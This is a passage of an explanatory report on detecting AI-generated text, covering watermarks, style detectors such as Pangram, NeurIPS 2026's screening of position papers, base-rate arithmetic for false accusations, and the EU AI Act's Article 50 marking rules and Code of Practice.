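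OpenAI said on 5 October that it would add the textGrain watermark to eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex for users in the EU over the following weeks. Customers who build on its models can switch the watermark on in any country, but it is off by default and available only for some models. Researchers and expert organisations can apply for approval to use the detector. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking and detection as "early technologies with significant limitations".

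ChatGPT text from a user outside the EU may therefore carry no mark, even when it comes from the same model that produces marked text for EU users. A new model version is the main reason to expect a sudden loss of accuracy in a style detector, but watermark detection can depend more on the user's location, the product and its settings than on the model version.

### What a mark cannot show

A watermark is evidence that a particular company's model chose many of the words, but not that it supplied the ideas. If Claude translates a person's article, it chooses every word of the translation, so the text carries a full watermark. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises a similar concern about press releases that people draft and then ask Claude to clean up.

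The risk is smaller for proofreading than for translation. A model that corrects only grammar and punctuation copies nearly every word from the draft, so it makes few word choices of its own that can carry the mark, and Anthropic says the corrections may be too few to detect. The test cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Someone may also have changed the facts or the argument after the model finished but left enough of its wording for the mark to survive.

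Sander and colleagues found that a model trained on output marked by TextSeal inherits a detectable trace of the mark. A company could use this trace to show that a competitor had trained on its model's answers. But inheritance also makes the source of a text less certain, because a weak trace could, in principle, come from a model that the key's owner never operated.

The absence of a mark is even weaker evidence of who wrote a text, because each key detects only its owner's models. Suppose people wrote 500 of 1,000 essays, a model that watermarks its text wrote 250, and models that don't wrote the other 250. A detector that catches 80% of marked texts, with a 1% false positive rate, would flag about 208 essays, 200 of them from the watermarking model. Models would also have written about 298, or 38%, of the roughly 792 essays it didn't flag.

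## Oversight that relies on knowing where a text came from

Institutions already rely on style detectors and watermarks, despite the gaps in both. Conferences use them to reject papers, journals use them to screen manuscripts, and the EU now requires companies to make their models' output detectable. The harm from a wrong result depends on how the institution uses it.

### How NeurIPS screened its position papers

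The position paper track at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, publishes papers that argue for a point of view. In 2026 the track's rules required people to write the papers substantially themselves, using AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and to declare how they had used it. According to NeurIPS (2026), the track's chairs used version 3.3.2 of the detector Pangram to check compliance.

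Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and flags each window it rates more than 75% likely to contain machine text. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged. At these settings, 273 of 969 submissions scored 100%. As a control, the chairs ran Pangram on 159 papers from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release. None scored 50% or more.

A few machine-written sentences might be enough to trigger a long window, so the chairs repeated the analysis with windows of about 100 words. The share of submissions scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The shorter windows also made real machine text harder to catch, since three of ten test papers written by ChatGPT now scored below 90%. The chairs then applied these rules:

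| Score | Further condition | Outcome | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None | Rejected, normally without appeal | 77 |
| At least 80% | An author had another rejected paper, or had submitted several solo papers with at least one scoring this high | Rejected, normally without appeal | 79 |
| At least 50% | The author denied using AI or made no declaration | Rejected, normally without appeal | 22 |
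| 80% to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors could show that they had followed the policy | 123 |

The chairs' own tests were too small to establish a low error rate. They found no errors in 159 papers, but the false positive rate could still be as high as 1.9%. At that rate, about 18 papers would be wrongly flagged if people had written all 969. The chairs cite other audits that found rates below 0.1%, which would mean less than one wrongly flagged paper in 969.

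The chairs also tested whether Pangram could distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of AI. They took ten 100-word passages from the 2022 papers and had GPT-5.5 edit, rewrite or replace them. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted edits. With only ten passages, though, a true error rate of 26% for any one kind of edit could still produce no errors. Requiring a high score protects authors against a single stray error, but less against a repeated one. Errors could repeat when an author has a model polish a whole paper, because every window then gets the same kind of editing.

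The rule for authors with another rejected paper has a similar weakness. If Pangram mistakenly classifies a person's natural style as machine-written, it will probably do so in all of that person's papers. The first false positive then lowers the threshold for the next paper from 90% to 80%.

Whether an author who broke the rule was caught also depended on which chatbot they had used. In Nakajima and Mizuno's tests, the same version of Pangram missed 6.5% of rewrites by one model and 79.8% by another.

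### Other uses of detectors

Nakajima and Mizuno note that *PNAS Nexus*, a journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, lists Pangram among the tools it uses to assess submissions. Pangram also rated a winning story from the Commonwealth Foundation Short Story Prize 100% machine-generated, according to *When is detecting AI-generated text worthwhile?* (Jessica, 2026).

Peer reviews raise the same problem, because an editor relies on a reviewer's own judgement. Pangram analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026, another large AI conference, and labelled 15,899 of them, or 21%, fully machine-generated. As a control, the company ran its detector on reviews from 2022, and it labelled none of them fully machine-generated. Even a false positive rate of 0.1% would account for only about 76 of the flagged reviews, so false positives are unlikely to explain the total. The true share could be higher if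 the detector missed some machine-generated reviews.

### What a failed release does to accusations

Suppose a conference receives 10,000 submissions, 2,000 of them machine-rewritten, and its detector flags 1% of human texts. If the detector catches 99% of the machine texts, it flags 1,980 of them and 80 human ones, so about 4% of the flagged texts are human. Then a new model is released, and the detector catches only 3.8% of its texts, as happened with Muse-Glimmer and detectors trained on Meta's earlier models. If every author who uses a model switches to the new one, the detector flags 76 machine texts and 80 human ones. About half of the flagged texts are now human, although the false positive rate is still 1%.

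Authors usually switch gradually, and the damage grows slowly at first.

| Share of machine texts from the new release | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | False accusations | Machine texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,980 | 80 | 4% | 20 |
| 50% | 1,028 | 80 | 7% | 972 |
| 90% | 266 | 80 | 23% | 1,734 |
| 100% | 76 | 80 | 51% | 1,924 |

The conference sees only the total number of flags, which falls from 2,060 to 156, so it could easily conclude that authors had started following the rules.

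The odds that a flag is correct are

$$\frac{P(\text{machine}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{human}\mid\text{flag})}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where $\pi$ is the share of submissions that are machine-written, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Here the first factor is 1/4. The second falls from 99 to 3.8, so the odds fall from about 25 to 1 to slightly worse than even.

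A very low false positive rate protects people from false accusations even when the detector misses most machine text. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.02% of old abstracts and correctly flagged 20.2% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites as at least partly machine-written. At those rates, it would flag 404 of the 2,000 machine texts in the example and about two of the human ones, so fewer than 1% of accusations would be false. It would also miss the other 1,596 machine texts, and its false positive rate may be higher on new human writing.

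A company that wants to keep machine text out of a model's training data can accept more false positives, because nobody is accused when its filter wrongly discards a human document. This holds only if the filter does not mainly discard one group's writing. Missed machine text matters more. A filter that failed as in the table's last row would leave 1,924 of the 2,000 machine texts in the data.

### Estimates for a whole literature

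Without judging any single paper, researchers can estimate how much of a literature models helped to write. Nakajima and Mizuno cite two such estimates. Liang and colleagues estimated that up to 22% of computer science papers contained model-modified text by September 2024. Kobak and colleagues (2025) found that models had helped with at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and with about 40% in some combinations of country and field.

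Both methods rely on words that models use more often than people. Suppose a share $q$ of human abstracts contains at least one such marker word, and a share $m$ of machine-edited abstracts does. If models edited a share $a$ of all abstracts, the share containing a marker word is

$$p=(1-a)q+am,\qquad\text{so}\qquad a=\frac{p-q}{m-q}.$$

Liang and colleagues learn typical word frequencies from known human and machine text, then solve for $a$. Kobak and colleagues instead project $q$ from the years before ChatGPT. They don't need to know $m$ to find a minimum for $a$. Because $m-q$ cannot exceed 1, $a$ is at least the excess $p-q$.

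When a new release stops using the marker words, $m$ falls and both estimates can fall with it. The table uses invented figures, with $q$ fixed at 5%.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts that models edited | 25% | 40% |
| Edited abstracts with a marker word | 60% | 20% |
| All abstracts with a marker word | 18.75% | 11% |
| Minimum estimate, $p-q$ | 13.75% | 6% |
| Estimate that still assumes $m=60\%$ | 25% | 11% |

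Use of models rises by more than half, but both estimates fall by more than half. The minimum is still correct, though much less informative, and the other estimate is wrong. Authors can cause the same problem by deleting words known as signs of a chatbot, such as "delve".

If people start using the marker words themselves, the estimates become too high. Suppose $q$ rises to 15% while researchers still assume 5%. The estimated minimum for model use would then be 10%, even if nobody used a model. Ren and colleagues found this kind of error in a word-based method applied to human writing from 2020.

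Looking for new marker words each year helps researchers detect text from new models. It does not account for changes in how people write, because the most recent writing that certainly predates chatbots gets older every year.

Using a detector instead of marker words leads to the same problem. The detector's flag rate takes the place of $p$, and its false and true positive rates take the place of $q$ and $m$. In the conference example, the flag rate after the switch is 1.56%. If the organisers still assumed a 99% catch rate, they would estimate that models had rewritten 0.6% of submissions, when the true figure is 20%.

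### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to mark their models' output. It distinguishes providers, which offer AI systems, from deployers, which use them professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

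The law requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read, and to give people outside the company a way to check for the mark. The marking and detection methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but only as far as is technically feasible. Regulators can take cost and the state of the art into account.

Providers do not have to mark grammar corrections, minor stylistic polishing or, according to the guidelines, translations. They must mark summaries, as well as paraphrases that change a text's style, structure and meaning. Source code and the comments within it are exempt, as are very short outputs such as single words and captions.

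Deployers have a separate duty to put a visible label on text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. No label is necessary if a person has reviewed the text and a named person or organisation takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If an AI system substantially changes the text after an editor approves it, the exemption no longer applies.

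Stan (2026), in *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one*, objects that EU law lets a publisher print a wholly machine-written article without a label, while a watermark may appear in an email that Claude merely proofread. Stan is right about the contrast, but the label and the watermark serve different purposes. Under the exemption for reviewed articles, human responsibility matters more than who chose the words. NeurIPS took the opposite view for position papers and prohibited substantial machine writing even if the authors had checked every line. Neither a watermark nor a style detector can show that a person checked the facts, so a publisher relying on the EU exemption needs records of its editing.

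Private individuals do not have to label AI output when their use is purely personal, and the Commission gives students using AI for homework as an example. Schools can still set their own rules, and the chatbot's provider must still mark its output.

Systems already on the market before 2 August had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. Jarovsky (2026) reports the end of that grace period in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. Companies do not have to mark output generated before 2 August, so a large stock of unmarked machine text will remain in circulation. Companies that violate the duty can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

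### The June 2026 Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on 10 June, gives companies a way to show that they comply with Article 50. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. The European Commission (2026) lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories.

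For images, audio, video and text inside a file such as a PDF, signatories generally have to use both signed metadata and a watermark. Plain text that someone can copy and paste cannot carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Signatories must apply it to any plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though the Code says the watermark may be less reliable there than in very long text. For comparison, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages.

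The Code requires signatories to measure error rates on texts of different lengths and kinds, before a system's launch and regularly afterwards, but it does not set a minimum detection rate. A company could therefore follow the Code while its detector missed a considerable share of short texts.

The Code treats forensic detection, its term for detection that needs no mark, as an optional addition. Its drafters judged that such detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements, and published this judgement shortly after NeurIPS had rejected 178 papers on the basis of one. The two decisions do not strictly conflict, because the Code concerns how a provider makes its own output detectable and does not prevent a conference from using Pangram. But the Code gives an author who contests a rejection a reason to ask for more evidence than a detector's score.

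### Open-weight models and separate keys

The program that picks each word of a model's output also adds the watermark. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run that program themselves, and leave the watermark out. Style detectors fail on Muse-Glimmer's text, and institutions cannot count on a watermark instead because the model is open-weight.

The law covers only part of this gap. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that offers a complete AI system under an open licence must mark the system's output. A company that releases only the model does not have to, although the Commission encourages it to build in a mark. If another company turns the model into a chatbot, that company becomes responsible for marking the output, but someone who runs the model privately does not.

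Each provider's watermark has its own key and needs its own detector, so the chance of a false positive rises with each provider checked. If a journal ran ten providers' detectors on every manuscript, and each detector had an independent 1% false positive rate, the journal would flag 9.6% of unmarked manuscripts.

Signatories of the Code must make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can agree on a standard way to send a text to several detectors, build a shared detector, or add a publicly readable signpost that identifies which detector to use. A signpost would avoid most of the extra false positives, because the journal would need to run only one detector. For pasted text, however, the signpost would have to be in the wording, so rewriting could remove it.

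### Who may use the detectors

The Code allows signatories to restrict access to watermark detectors for plain text to verified experts, because the results can be misleading. These experts include regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. Restricting access also makes it harder for someone to keep editing a text until the watermark disappears. The restriction is supposed to end once better methods become standard.

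*Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* (Ball, 2026) objects that most people who encounter a marked text cannot check it. The problem is worse for someone facing an accusation, since a university may be able to run a test that its student cannot repeat. The Code offers a partial remedy by letting users of a detector request a signed result with a timestamp and a digital fingerprint of the text. A university could give this result to the student, who could then at least confirm which text the university had tested.

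The law firm Holland & Hart points out that Anthropic's planned detection service could let judges and opposing lawyers test court filings, but that a watermark would not show who did the research or exercised legal judgement. Some judges require lawyers to disclose any use of AI, while others require them to certify that they have verified the contents. A watermark could help enforce a disclosure rule, but it would not show whether the lawyer had checked the cases.

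### Metadata, logs and drafting records

Signed metadata is a note inside a file that records where the file came from. The provider computes a digital fingerprint of the content and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the content is changed, it no longer matches the signed fingerprint. IPTC, a standards body for media metadata, considers C2PA the only technology that meets the Code's criteria for signed metadata. C2PA is an open standard that some camera manufacturers also use.

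A valid signature is much stronger evidence than a detector's score, because forging one would require the secret key. But metadata is easy to lose, for example when an author copies a chatbot's answer into a new document. Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude* describes a free public tool that reads these signatures without the file leaving the user's device, but the tool does not check text.

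A provider can also keep a log of its model's answers and search that log for a questioned text. This works even for text with too little choice of words to carry a watermark, and a change in the model's writing style does not affect it. However, the provider must store, in some form, what its users received, which creates a privacy risk. The Code permits logs only as a supplement to other methods. Users must have control over what the provider stores and for how long, so a log may no longer exist when a dispute begins.

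Of these methods, only drafting records can provide positive evidence of human work. For the 123 papers open to appeal, NeurIPS asked for an online version history that marked the paper before any AI editing, just after the heaviest AI editing, and in its final version. The authors had to show that the model had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes. The chairs expect such records to become standard.

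Authors can fake a version history by retyping machine text in stages, and an AI agent could probably automate this. A missing history is also weak evidence of machine writing, because many people write offline or save over old drafts. An institution that plans to ask for version histories should therefore say so before people start writing.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it most easily fails | Useful for open-weight models run privately? |
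|---|---|---|---|
| Style detector | The text resembles machine text it has learned or assumes | A new release writes differently | Yes, if it recognises the model's style |
| Watermark | One provider's model chose many of the words | Short text, rewriting or translation | Only if the user leaves it on |
| Signed metadata | One provider's system produced or processed the file | Someone copies the text out of the file | Rarely |
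| Provider log | The provider's system produced matching text | The provider deletes the log, or someone rewrites the text | No |
| Drafting record | How the text developed | The author kept no drafts or faked them | Yes |

### Should a verdict count against a person?

One argument for acting on a detector's verdict is that doing nothing also causes harm. Reviewers are often unpaid, and a convincing but careless machine-written paper can take hours to check. The NeurIPS chairs argue that submitting such text shifts the work of checking it from authors to reviewers. They also found so many apparent violations that they could not rely on authors' declarations. If an institution bans machine writing but never checks for it, authors who follow the rule are at a disadvantage.

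The best commercial detectors also make few mistakes on the texts that independent researchers have tested. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of Epoch AI's 495 human passages. People who judge a text by instinct have no measured error rate, so banning detectors could expose authors to less reliable suspicions.

However, a false positive rate measured on one collection of texts may not apply to the writing being checked. Dutta and colleagues found that detectors flagged one side's political posts more often than the other's, and human writing also changes over time. An accused person usually cannot examine how the detector reached its score, and will find it hard to prove that no machine was involved, especially without saved drafts.

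Detecting machine-written text is also not enough to enforce most rules, which depend on how the writer used the model. NeurIPS permitted copy-editing with AI but prohibited substantive rewriting, and the chairs acknowledge that authors who use AI extensively and responsibly are often indistinguishable from those who break the policy. They conclude that the responsible authors should have to document their work. This is reasonable for people who knowingly rely on a model, but anyone the detector flags by mistake would have to do the same.

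Heavier penalties should therefore require stronger evidence. A high detector score is enough reason to ask an author for drafts or an explanation, which takes up some of an innocent person's time. For a rejection, and even more for a finding of misconduct, an institution needs evidence that does not come from the same detector, and the author should be able to appeal. That evidence could include false references or an inability to explain the argument, although both can also occur in work that people wrote themselves. Running the detector on another paper by the same author does not provide independent evidence.

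By that standard, the NeurIPS procedure was strongest for the 123 papers whose authors could submit drafts and weakest for the 77 rejected on the score alone. Most of those 77 rejections were probably correct, given the low error rates in outside audits, but the chairs could have offered the same appeal for all 301 papers if they had been willing to read more evidence.

### Checks after each release

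Nakajima and Mizuno recommend treating a detector's published accuracy as provisional and checking it again with every new model release. An institution can do this without building a detector of its own:

1. On the day of a release, generate a few hundred texts with the new version and measure how many the detector catches. Include rewrites of human drafts as well as texts written from scratch.
2. Compare the new version's vocabulary with that of versions the detector handles well. A large gap is a warning sign.
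3. After every detector update, test older model versions again, because a detector that learns a new style can miss an old one.
4. Measure false positives on recent writing by people who worked under supervision or were paid to write without AI. Check each kind of writing and each group of writers separately.
5. Record the detector's version, settings and threshold with every verdict. Pangram retired version 3.3.2 at the end of September, so a NeurIPS author who wanted to repeat the analysis now might be unable to.

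The institution can then calculate whether the detector is still accurate enough to support accusations. Suppose the institution wants at most 1% of accusations to be false, and 20% of submissions are machine-rewritten. By the odds formula, a detector that catches 99% of machine text can wrongly flag at most 0.25% of human text. If the catch rate falls to 3.8%, that maximum falls to just under 0.01%, or about one human text in 10,000.

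Verifying such a low rate is much harder than achieving it in theory. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.25%, an institution would have to test about 1,200 human-written texts and get no false positives. The lower limit would require about 31,000, and a journal is likely to have far fewer recent texts of known origin. Suspending accusations about texts that may come from the new version is more practical.

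Running many detectors together offers some protection until an update arrives. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study, the detectors for the 22 earlier versions together caught 82.2% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites, although none was trained on its text. But the full set of 23 wrongly flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, which would be about 950 of the 8,000 human submissions in the example. That error rate might be acceptable for choosing which papers an editor reads more closely, but not for rejecting them.

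The institution should also stop treating an unflagged text as cleared. After the complete switch in the example, 19.5% of unflagged submissions are machine-rewritten, compared with 20% of all submissions, so a "human" verdict gives an editor almost no information about whether a text was machine-rewritten.
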